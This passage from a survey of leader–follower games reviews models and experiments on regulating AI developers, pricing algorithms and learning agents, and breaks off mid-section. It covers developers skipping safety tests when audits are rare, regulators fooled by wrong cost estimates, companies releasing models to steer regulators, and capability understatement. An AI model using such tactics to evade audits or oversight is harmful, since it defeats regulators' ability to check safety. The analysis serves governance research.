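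This doesn't hold in every game. If the developer in the audit game sets its testing policy once a year and the regulator adjusts its audits every week, the developer can skip slightly less than one test in six. The regulator then has no reason to audit. The developer earns nearly 0.17 and the regulator about −1.67. The regulator could get close to −0.25 if it changed its audit rate much more slowly than developers adapted.

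## Mathematical models of regulators and AI developers

The theorems so far apply to leaders and followers of any kind. Models built specifically for AI describe the parties and their choices in more detail, but most leave out learning, revision or both.

### Safety floors for two companies in a chain

Many AI products pass through two companies. A generalist trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to one use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study which of the two a regulator should target. In the simplest version of their game, the order of moves is:

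1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for each company. Either floor may be zero.
2. The companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds a model with safety level x, at a cost of x².
4. The specialist raises the safety level to y, at a cost of (y − x)².
5. The product earns revenue y, which the companies share as agreed.

The regulator leads both companies, and the generalist leads the specialist. Everyone knows the floors and all the costs. A company can withdraw, in which case both companies get a payoff of 0, but it cannot break the rules.

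Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. The outcomes under four sets of floors are:

| Floors | Generalist's level x | Final level y | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

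A floor of 0.49 lowers the product's safety, even though the unregulated product is already safer than that, because it changes what happens if the generalist invests nothing. Without the floor, a specialist that received a model with no safety work would stop at 0.25. With the floor, it has to reach 0.49. The generalist therefore gains by investing nothing, since it saves 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue. With an equal split, every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and a floor just above 0.375 lowers the product's safety by a quarter.

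Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires for any fixed split that gives both companies a share. A floor can also backfire when the companies bargain over the split. If they choose the split that maximizes their total payoff under the 0.49 floor, the generalist takes about 88 percent of the revenue and does half of the safety work. The specialist ends up with nothing, and safety still falls to 0.49.

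A floor of 1 on the specialist alone raises safety, but the generalist then invests just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing. Adding a floor of 0.5 for the generalist divides the work equally, and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They could not achieve this by promising it to each other, because once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 (0.313 instead of 0.25). The generalist would then earn only 0.125.

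By the same calculation, if the regulator dropped the specialist's floor after the generalist had built its model, the generalist would end up with 0.125, less than it earns with no regulation. The model excludes such a revision because the floors never change. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly and that customers pay for safety. Laufer and colleagues relax part of this by adding performance as a second attribute. In some of the nearly 50,000 cases they solved numerically, weak floors that fell mainly on the specialist still backfired.

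### A laboratory that chooses when to release

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make an AI laboratory the leader. The laboratory has a new model that helps both to attack software and to defend it, and it commits to a period in which only defenders can use the model before everyone can. The game has no regulator, so it doesn't cover how a laboratory might release a model to influence a regulator's decision.

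The followers are an attacker and a defender, who know the release schedule and can see each other's progress. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to find the flaw. A better model raises the weekly chance of completing each step except shipping and installation.

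Landolt and colleagues had a language model play five security experts, who estimated these chances from benchmark results. For a single flaw, the estimates imply the following average times, ignoring exploits derived from patches. GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model, and the other two are from Anthropic:

| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks until the exploit is ready | Weeks until the patch ships |
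|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 10 |

Better models for both sides bring patches sooner and exploits even sooner. In the full game, with two flaws and a horizon of 48 weeks, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's payoff barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw counts as −1. If the attacker instead stays one generation behind, the defender's payoff rises to −9.47. The defender therefore benefits from having a better model than the attacker, but gains almost nothing when both sides improve equally. Withholding the new model from everyone doesn't help either, because both sides stay equal.

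The laboratory's payoff is the defenders' payoff minus 0.05 for each week of delay. It does best by giving defenders 24 weeks, which raises their payoff by 3.48 compared with an immediate public release. Keeping the attacker behind for all 48 weeks would raise the defenders' payoff by only 3.75 and double the deduction for delay.

The 24-week figure has little empirical support. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the cost of delay, so they picked a value at which the best period was neither zero nor the maximum. With one flaw, the best period is 12 weeks. The case for some head start is stronger. When they varied the capability estimates at random, a head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of draws, depending on the pair of models. But their analysis still assumes that the laboratory counts the defender's losses as its own, that access doesn't leak, and that attackers can't get an equally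 good model elsewhere.

Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release. This shows that defenders can use a head start, but it does not show how many attacks the head start prevented. In the model, the laboratory sets the early-access period once, for one release. Landolt and colleagues leave repeated releases to future work, so defenders in the model never have to decide whether to trust a laboratory that cut an earlier period short.

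### Testing an algorithm for swap regret

Pricing software is a follower that learns. In simulations, some pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without communicating, and US courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they find sellers liable for collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators test such algorithms for swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. The regulator leads by announcing the test, which stays fixed. Each seller sees what it sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices.

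In every round, the seller records the probability its algorithm gave each price, the price it charged and the quantity it sold. For each pair of prices p and q, the regulator estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging q whenever it charged p. The swap regret is the sum, over all p, of the largest such gain for each p.

To estimate what the seller would have sold at a price q in rounds when it charged something else, the regulator uses the rounds when it charged q. If the algorithm had a 2 percent chance of choosing q in one of those rounds, the regulator multiplies that round's sales by 50. It enters zero for every other round. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy for prices the algorithm rarely tries. The regulator therefore adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, and the seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target.

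Suppose there are k possible prices, the highest is p_max, and the algorithm always gives each price a probability of at least π. Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (k·p_max/r)² · (1/π + 1)².

A seller whose regret is at most r then passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every cost the regulator considers plausible fails with probability at least 1 − α.

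With five prices up to 1, a target of 0.1, α of 5 percent and π of 1 percent, T is about 352 million. A seller that set a new price every second would need about 11 years. Halving the target quadruples T. Trying each price more often lowers T, but experiments cost the seller money. To guarantee each of the five prices a probability of 1 percent, an algorithm may have to choose at random in 5 percent of rounds, which can raise its regret by as much as 0.05.

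*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that the algorithm try every price. For an untried price, the regulator assumes the highest sales that the data allow. If a shop charges $2.99 and never $3.00, the regulator can assume at most that the shop would have sold as much at $3.00, because sales don't rise with the price. The shop's extra regret is therefore no more than a cent per sale.

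Testing for ordinary regret would miss some high prices. In an example from the 2024 paper, a seller can recognize buyers with low valuations. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it has swap regret. The 2025 paper proves that a seller can also steer a mean-based rival to high prices without such information. Both sellers then earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has ordinary regret in the long run.

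A seller also has a selfish reason to want its algorithm to pass. If the test shows that regret is below 2r, then by Hartline's V + Cr bound, a rival cannot have gained more than 2Cr over its Stackelberg value, even if the rival knew the algorithm and planned around it.

Even with this protection, the Stackelberg value may involve high prices, because a rival can commit to a high price and the algorithm's best response may be to raise its own. The rival would then have swap regret, so the regulator has to test both sellers to rule this out. A pass also covers only the recorded rounds, so an algorithm that flips a coin at the start to decide whether to collude will pass if it happens to compete.

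A more serious weakness is that the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs, so it uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, a common trial-and-error algorithm. One seller had a cost of 0.1 and usually charged 0.60, although its best equilibrium price was 0.50. Its estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. The worker who pretended to have a better outside job gained in a similar way, but here nobody intends the deception. Such a pass doesn't protect the seller from manipulation, because its regret is low only at the wrong cost. The seller can avoid this problem by running the test with its true cost.

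These estimates came from a million rounds. With the simulation's 19 prices and 1 percent rate of experimentation, the formula would require more than 600 trillion rounds to guarantee that precision with 95 percent confidence. The formula covers the worst case, so a regulator may learn a lot from fewer rounds, but the guarantee wouldn't apply.

The test would be less useful for safety rules than for prices. In the audit game, a developer that always skips testing has no swap regret if the regulator audits 10 percent of releases. A pass would show that the developer responds well to the audit rate, which makes it predictable, but not that its products are safe.

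### Populations that learn by imitation

Evolutionary game theory can let every party learn. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models populations of users, developers and regulators. Users choose whether to trust an AI system, developers whether to build it safely, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. There is no leader, and the members of each population copy behavior that has worked well for others.

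Trust can be a mistake for users who can't tell regulators apart. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a similar game in which a safe system is worth b to a user and an unsafe one is worth εb, where ε can be negative. If ε is −1, trusting has a positive average payoff only when more than half of all systems are safe. Users who know the regulators' reputations can instead trust a system only if its regulator is effective. *Trust AI Regulation?* finds that this conditional trust leads to effective regulation, which in turn leads to safe systems and user trust, if enforcement doesn't cost too much.

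Later models add other checks on developers and regulators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) introduces commentators who can investigate developers or watch over regulators. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users and developers meet repeatedly, and trusting a developer means checking on it less often. Developers adapt to how much users check, and the paper warns that companies can therefore shift growing risks onto users.

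Regulators that learn by imitation change their behavior without ever announcing a rule, so they make no commitment and forgo its gains. Suppose many regulators and developers play the audit game, and each strategy spreads in proportion to how much better than average it does. Play then cycles around the equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Over full cycles, the regulators' average payoff is −1.67, the same as in that equilibrium, whereas they could get −0.25 with commitment.

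### Where the general theorems help

The four main models compare as follows:

| Model | Leader | What followers know | Do followers learn? | Can the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Regulator, then generalist | Floors and all costs | No | No |
| Landolt and colleagues | AI laboratory | Release schedule and each other's progress | No | No |
| Hartline and colleagues | Regulator | The test and their own sales | Yes | No |
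| *Trust AI Regulation?* | Nobody | What pays off for others, and sometimes regulators' reputations | Yes, by imitation | Enforcement varies, but nobody announces a rule |

None of these models combines a learning developer with a regulator that announces a rule and later revises it. The general theorems can fill part of this gap. For example, a specialist that faces a safety floor of 0.49 earns only 0.005 more by complying than by walking away, and a learning specialist might take a very long time to notice so small a difference. The generalist can solve this by increasing the specialist's gain from complying, as a regulator does when it audits slightly above the threshold. If the generalist raises its own safety level from 0 to 0.1, it gives up 0.01 and the specialist's gain rises to 0.093. The final safety level is still 0.49, so the floor also backfires when the specialist has to learn.

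The theorems are less informative about revisions, because most of them need a very large number of rounds. A pricing algorithm may go through millions of rounds, but a large AI developer releases only a few major models a year. At four releases a year, even 1,000 rounds would take 250 years. Theories in which developers look ahead or judge a regulator by its record are more relevant on this time scale. But the reputation bounds assume a new developer for each release, rather than a few large companies that deal with the same regulator for years.

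A regulator can also announce in advance how its rule will change. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes safeguards for laboratories' internal AI systems that tighten automatically when capabilities grow faster, much as bank capital rules tighten during credit booms. The proposal is not a game model, but it resembles the contingent audit rule that rises with the developer's gain from skipping. Tightening the safeguards would not break a promise, because developers could foresee it. However, Mehta would leave the final size of the safeguards to a public coordinator, who might be tempted to relax them once developers had complied. Developers would also have a reason to understate their capabilities, as in the ratchet effect, because the requirements depend on measured capabilities.

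## Simulations: rule-makers facing learning agents

Simulations can combine learning followers with a leader that keeps changing its rule, which none of the models in the previous section did. Most of these simulations concern taxes or online markets, not AI safety. But an AI regulator would share their main difficulty of judging a rule while followers are still adapting to it.

### A tax planner and its taxpayers

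In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a tax planner and its taxpayers at the same time. The taxpayers are four or ten simulated workers who move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the workers share the revenue equally.

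Training has two loops, both using reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they have led to high rewards. In the inner loop, each worker learns to maximize its utility, which rises with its after-tax income and falls with its labor. In the outer loop, the planner learns to maximize social welfare.

The two loops disturb each other. A new tax changes which behavior pays best, so the workers have to learn again. Meanwhile, the planner may draw the wrong conclusion from workers that haven't adjusted yet. If it raises a rate and they keep working as before, the higher rate looks better than it is. Zheng and colleagues' remedy was to let the workers get ahead:

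1. The workers first train without taxes for tens of millions of steps. The cost of labor starts low and rises gradually, because otherwise they might learn to do nothing.
2. Taxes then begin with a cap of 10 percent, which rises over the next 27 million steps.
3. The planner at first has to set rates almost at random, so that the workers learn how to respond to many different taxes. Only then does it begin to optimize.

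This second phase, with taxes, lasts a billion steps, or about ten million simulated tax years.

The main baseline was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly income responds to taxes. In a simple economy where everyone acts once, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the grid economy with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 8 percent on a weighted sum of the workers' utilities and by 12 percent on the product of equality and productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent.

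The planner achieved this even though the workers learned to avoid taxes by moving income between years. Suppose the tax is 50 percent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10 percent on the rest. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 60.

However, the workers could not emigrate or hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on excluding such responses and on how welfare is defined. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the formula always did better than US federal rates on the workers' utilities but often did worse on equality times productivity. The planner also could not change a tax after the workers had earned the income, so the simulation leaves out the kind of revision a planner would be most tempted to make.

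### A platform that waits for sellers to adapt

Shopping sites such as Amazon decide which sellers to display most prominently, in a "buy box". Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a platform to use this power to keep prices down. Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, choose among five prices from 0.95 to 2.10. They set their prices by Q-learning, which can lead them to collude. The platform sets a price threshold, which may depend on the sellers' current prices, and hides any seller that charges more.

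Each training episode has two phases. For 50,000 steps, the sellers learn under the platform's rule and the platform receives no reward. For the next 30 steps, the sellers stop learning, and the platform's reward is the consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. The platform then adjusts its rule and the sellers start exploring again. Training takes 50 million steps, or about 1,000 episodes.

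The paper's demand formula shows why the platform should wait for the sellers to adjust. If both sellers charge about 1.81, the surplus is 0.41 per step. If the platform then sets a threshold of 1.24, it hides both sellers and the surplus drops to 0. Once they cut their prices to 1.24, the surplus rises to 0.94. A platform that learned from every step would see the loss first and might never discover the gain.

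The experiments support this. Platforms trained in two phases brought the surplus close to its maximum of about 0.94, with both sellers displayed and charging the lowest profitable price. Platforms that received a reward at every step did no better than the best hand-designed rule from earlier research, which displays only one seller at a time.

A rule can fit one situation too closely. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' cost to 1.38 or 1.67, a platform with a single fixed threshold produced no surplus. Thresholds that varied with the sellers' prices performed much better, provided the platform had also trained with random prices in 40 percent of the reward steps.

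The training procedure favors the platform in two ways. The platform's reward ignores whatever buyers lose while the sellers adapt, which a real regulator has to count. The sellers also return to heavy exploration after each rule change, whereas a real company may keep its old habits for much longer.

Both studies are designed to give the followers time to adapt, which makes the rule-maker the slower side and therefore the leader. This design affects the result. In the audit game, for example, the regulator loses the benefit of commitment if it reacts faster than developers adapt. Brero and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation of electricity markets by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin in which a learning regulator without this leader-follower structure left society worse off than collusion did.

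In *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing*, Maddux, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025) let the followers adapt between the leader's changes but give the leader less information. An authority sets charging prices in each district to spread electric taxis across a city. The taxi companies compete until they are close to an equilibrium, and the authority sees only how far the taxis are from its target. It then tries the prices that, given the results so far, could plausibly bring the taxis closest to the target. The total excess distance over T price changes grows roughly as √T, so the average excess approaches zero. The proof assumes that similar prices lead to similar distances. That assumption fails for an audit rate, because the regulator's payoff drops abruptly at the developer's threshold.

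### Rule-makers and followers made of language models

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained networks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. A hundred copies play workers, who have different biographies and choose their weekly hours. Another copy plays the planner, which can shift each tax rate by up to 20 points a year. The model's weights never change, so both sides learn only from the record of past results in their prompts.

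The planner did better when it revised its taxes less often:

| Steps per tax year | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The runs with longer years also had more total steps, but the number of times the planner revised the tax varied much less, from about 23 to 47. The workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax, which explains why lengthening the year beyond 128 steps didn't help further.

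With seven tax brackets, the language-model planner's taxes produced 93 percent more welfare than US federal rates. Karten and colleagues' version of Saez's method, which searches around the planner's solution, produced 114 percent more. Saez's method also did better in a second comparison, with three brackets, although the paper's abstract reports gains over Saez's method. Zheng and colleagues' planner, by contrast, had beaten Saez's method. The two results are not directly comparable, because the economies differ and Karten and colleagues' benchmark started from their planner's own solution.

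In another version, the workers elected a planner every year. With 100 workers, the planner changed at almost every election, and each new one reset the taxes, so welfare jumped under a good planner and drifted under a poor one. With three workers, two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off.

These workers learn differently from those in *The AI Economist*. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a review of simulated economies, points out that language-model agents reason within the abilities they already have and don't gain lasting new strategies. They might therefore miss a tax dodge that a trained worker would find after millions of attempts. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing the rules of a simulated market while keeping the same agents and payoffs altered the results about as much as large differences between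 model families did.

*PolicySim* (2026) trains its simulated followers, who are social media users, on platform data and uses a trial-and-error algorithm to adapt the platform's interventions to them. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) checks a simulated leader against real followers. The leader is a controller that sets a quality target and a subsidy for computing costs, and the follower is a language-model agent that decides how much context, prompting and tool use to pay for. To keep its signals predictable, the controller may change the subsidy only slightly from one turn to the next.

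Wang trained the controller on a learned model of the agent's responses, but results in that model correlated only weakly with results from the real agent, so Wang restricted the controller to actions that had worked in real tests. Over 300 real turns, the restricted controller cut costs by 17.4 percent compared with a cautious baseline, without a statistically significant change in quality. A rule that looks best in a simulation may need correction even when the simulation imitates the followers the rule will govern.

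### Releasing a model to influence the regulator

A company may also be able to change the rules by changing what the regulator has to plan for. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied this in *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, using records of about 80,000 games between 13 language models. The games cover bargaining over a sum of money, trading, and persuasion. Two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to play for them. A regulator chooses the rules, such as whether the players may exchange messages and what they know about each other.

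For every set of rules, Shapira and colleagues calculated the average payoffs of each pair of models and found the Nash equilibria of the players' choice between models. The regulator picked the rules whose equilibrium was fairest or, in other runs, most efficient. The researchers then made one more model available to both players and repeated the calculation.

In their main example, the players bargain over a sum that shrinks with delay. Fairness is 1 − 4(p − 0.5)², where p is Alice's share, so an equal split scores 1 and a 60–40 split scores 0.96. Alice releases Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model:

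| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, under the old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After it, under new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, neither player knows how much the other loses from delay. Releasing the new model would make these rules less fair, so the regulator switches to rules under which both players know. Nobody then uses the new model, but Alice is better off than before and Bob is worse off.

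Alice can steer the regulator because it always picks the best rules for the models available. The regulator is in effect a best-responding follower, so anyone who can predict its response and add a model to the list moves first, as the leader. The new model only has to make the old rules a bad choice, even if it is useless under the new ones.

In this example, Alice would release the model even if the regulator promised never to change the rules, because using it under the old rules would earn her 0.51 instead of 0.49. Bob would get only 0.40. To deter her, the regulator would have to announce in advance that a release would lead to rules under which she earns less than 0.49, if such rules exist. It would then face the problem of time inconsistency again, because it would have to apply those rules even if others were fairer by that point.

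Shapira and colleagues conclude that regulators need rules that adapt to new technology. They report that a regulator that left its rules unchanged after a release did worse by its own measure in about 40 percent of cases. This is a reason to update rules rather than keep them fixed, but they did not test a regulator that commits to its response beforehand.

To see how common the effect is, they tried every possible addition to every group of at least two models, which gives 53,079 cases for each combination of game and regulatory goal. In the January 2026 version of the paper, neither player used the new model in about a third of the cases where one player gained and the other lost. An August revision counts a case only if the regulator also switched rules, and there the share varies with the game and the goal, up to about three in ten.

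Letting the regulator ban models can make the problem worse. In bargaining games with a regulator that maximizes fairness, allowing bans raised the share from 25.0 to 40.6 percent. With four models and eight sets of rules, a regulator has eight options, or 40 if it may also ban one model. The best options before and after a release can then differ more, and so can the players' payoffs. A regulator that can ban many models does better, because it can ban the new one and largely restore the original situation.

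These percentages do not predict how often companies would try this, because they give every possible release equal weight and assume that releasing a model costs nothing. Some of the switches may also be due to chance. The data average only about 17 games per pair of models under each set of rules, and the regulator in the example switches because of a 0.014 difference in fairness. The payoffs are also fixed averages, so neither the models nor the players learn. A company whose model performed differently after a change of rules might find the regulator harder to steer.

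### Do language models have low regret?

Many theorems about learning followers apply to language-model agents only if those agents have low regret. Park, Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, GPT-4o and several weaker models in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024). In each round, the model received the loss of every action in all earlier rounds and chose a probability for each action in the next one. The prompt included no instructions to minimize regret and no guidance on using the history.

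In most tests, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. This held for random costs, for costs that followed a trend and for repeated games between several language models. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms. In their explanations, the models often added up or averaged past results and then randomized, much as the exponential weights algorithm does.

Regret can grow slowly and still be large. Park and colleagues fitted regret to a power of the number of rounds. Over 500 rounds with random costs, the exponent was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for a standard no-regret algorithm. If those trends continued, halving average regret would require multiplying the number of rounds by about six for the algorithm and about 100 for GPT-4o.

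A no-regret guarantee must also hold against an opponent that reacts to the learner, and GPT-4 did worse against such opponents. In one test with two actions, the action to which GPT-4 gave the higher probability had a loss of 10 and the other had a loss of zero. A learner that always puts 80 percent on its favorite loses 8 per round on average, although playing one of the two actions throughout would have lost at most 5 per round on average. A no-regret learner limits its regret by keeping its probabilities close to even. Park and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, either in this test or in one where the better action alternated with some noise. They therefore decline to say whether language models are no-regret learners. A finite set of tests could not establish that they are, because the definition covers everything a leader might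 do.

The format of the record made a large difference. In another test, the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. When given the full history, GPT-4 followed the pattern and did better than any fixed action would have. When given only the total loss of each action, it had much higher regret than the standard algorithms. An agent given only totals resembles a mean-based learner, so it would probably be easier to exploit. Two developers using the same language model could therefore respond differently to the same regulator, depending on how they present the regulator's past audits to the model.

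Park and colleagues measured ordinary regret, not the swap regret that matters for followers with three or more actions. They also proposed training models directly to reduce regret, without examples of the right action. Small networks trained this way kept their regret low in the two tests that GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret for a single-layer network.

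## Experiments with people: laboratory games and enforcement trials

Simulated followers learn in the way a programmer chooses, but people have to work out what a leader is doing and whether it will continue. In the laboratory, economists have tested whether people respond to a commitment they can't see clearly. In the field, they have studied how drivers in India and fish vendors in Chile learned about enforcement and got around it.

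### When the follower sees the leader imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that a leader loses its whole advantage if there is even a slight chance that the follower misreads its choice. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with the following game. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
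|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader plays S, the follower's best response is also S, and the leader earns 4.80. If the follower does not see it, the leader prefers C whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader earns 3.20.

Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower that is certain the leader has played S will treat a C signal as an error and play S anyway, so the leader can switch to C and earn 6.40. If neither side randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to play C and the follower to ignore the signal.

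Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the noisy game also has a mixed equilibrium, which is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's game with 1 percent noise, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time in this equilibrium. A C signal is then equally likely to be an error or a real C, so the follower is indifferent between S and C. The follower answers C signals with S about 49 percent of the time, which makes the leader indifferent too, and the leader earns 4.78. With 10 percent noise, the leader would still earn 4.60.

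Theory did not settle which equilibrium players would reach. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2001) applied a wide range of learning and evolutionary processes to Bagwell's example. Almost all of these processes allowed the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

Huck and Müller's participants were 120 economics students in Berlin. Each noise level had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The number of leaders who chose S developed as follows:

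| Round | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

Noise made leaders hesitate at first, but more of them committed as they gained experience. Huck and Müller think leaders in the game without noise drifted away from S because they were bored. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four variants of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

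The followers did not play the mixed equilibrium either. With 1 percent noise, they answered only 4 of 18 C signals with S, and with 10 percent noise only 7 of 48. They were right to trust the signals, because so many leaders played C that 63 of these 66 signals were correct. Bagwell's argument holds only if the follower is so sure of the leader's choice that it dismisses any contrary evidence. A few leaders who deviate are enough to keep followers paying attention to the signals, which gives the other leaders a reason to commit.

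A follower may have to pay to find out what the leader did. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the leader's action were unobservable. A follower that is sure what it would see has no reason to pay, and if nobody looks, the leader has no reason to commit. In Morgan and Vardy's 2004 laboratory experiment, leaders kept most of their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. Followers looked less often as the cost rose, but at low costs they looked often enough to keep leaders committed, although their behavior didn't match any equilibrium. A regulator that wants its audit rate to deter developers should therefore make its record cheap to check.

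In these games, the followers faced a new leader in every round. *A Game of Thrones* (2015), by Debarun Kar and colleagues, instead studied attackers who face the same defender repeatedly. People recruited online played poachers on a map that rangers patrolled, and after each round the defender used a model of the poachers' behavior to plan new patrols. Earlier models fitted the poachers' past choices but ignored how those choices had turned out. Kar and colleagues' model, SHARP, assumes that poachers return to places like those where they succeeded and avoid places like those where they failed. It also accounts for people's tendency to misjudge probabilities. In experiments that lasted several weeks, the defender did better with SHARP than with the earlier models. The poachers encountered only a few of the possible kinds of target in the first rounds, so more data from those rounds would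 not have fixed the earlier models.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Before 2010, drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan rarely encountered drunk-driving checkpoints. The police wanted to introduce them but did not know whether to concentrate them on the worst roads or spread them out. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019) report a randomized trial they ran with the police to compare the two approaches.

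The trial covered 40 police stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011. Before the researchers assigned the treatments, each local police chief ranked the three best places for catching drunk drivers. One group of stations held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on the same day of the week where possible. Another group rotated checkpoints among the three places in a random order, and a control group held no checkpoints. The researchers also randomized the number of checkpoints per week, from one to three, and the length of the campaign, up to three months. Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 in the evening. Police confiscated the vehicle of any driver they caught, and the driver had to pay a fine of up to 2,000 rupees (about $50) to recover it.

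During the campaign and the 90 days after it, accidents and deaths changed as follows compared with the control stations:

| Stations | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating checkpoints | −29% | −30% |
| Fixed checkpoints | no significant change | no significant change |

The 17 and 25 percent figures are for rotating checkpoints alone in the paper's abstract, but for all stations with checkpoints in its results section. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the whole campaign prevented about 70 deaths.

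The advantage of rotation is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Stations with rotating checkpoints also had more daytime accidents during the campaign, perhaps because some people started drinking earlier. The police held only about 63 percent of the scheduled checkpoints. Banerjee registered *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* in 2017, nearly six years after the campaign, so the researchers had not publicly fixed their analysis in advance.

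The arrests help explain why rotation worked better. The police caught fewer drunk drivers per night at fixed checkpoints as the number of past checks grew, but not at rotating ones. After the first two weeks, they caught slightly more drunk drivers at the rotating checkpoints, even though two of the three places were worse than the fixed one. Drivers had evidently found out where the fixed checkpoint was and taken another road. Traffic past the checkpoints fell by 28 percent overall. Only 2 or 3 percent of drivers were drunk, so many sober drivers must have been avoiding the police too.

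Drivers learned much more slowly that the campaign was over. In the stations with rotating checkpoints, night accidents stayed almost as low in the 90 days after the campaign as they had been during it. Police also held one last checkpoint in each of 109 station areas, always at the second-best place. They caught 67 percent fewer drunk drivers where there had been a campaign than in control areas. This difference shrank with time since the campaign ended, and at the estimated rate it would have disappeared after about 91 days.

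### How the drivers learned

Duflo and colleagues explain these results with a multi-armed bandit model. A bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines, is one in which a player learns about an option only by trying it. Each night, a driver in the model chooses among three roads and staying at home. The driver has an estimate of each of the following:

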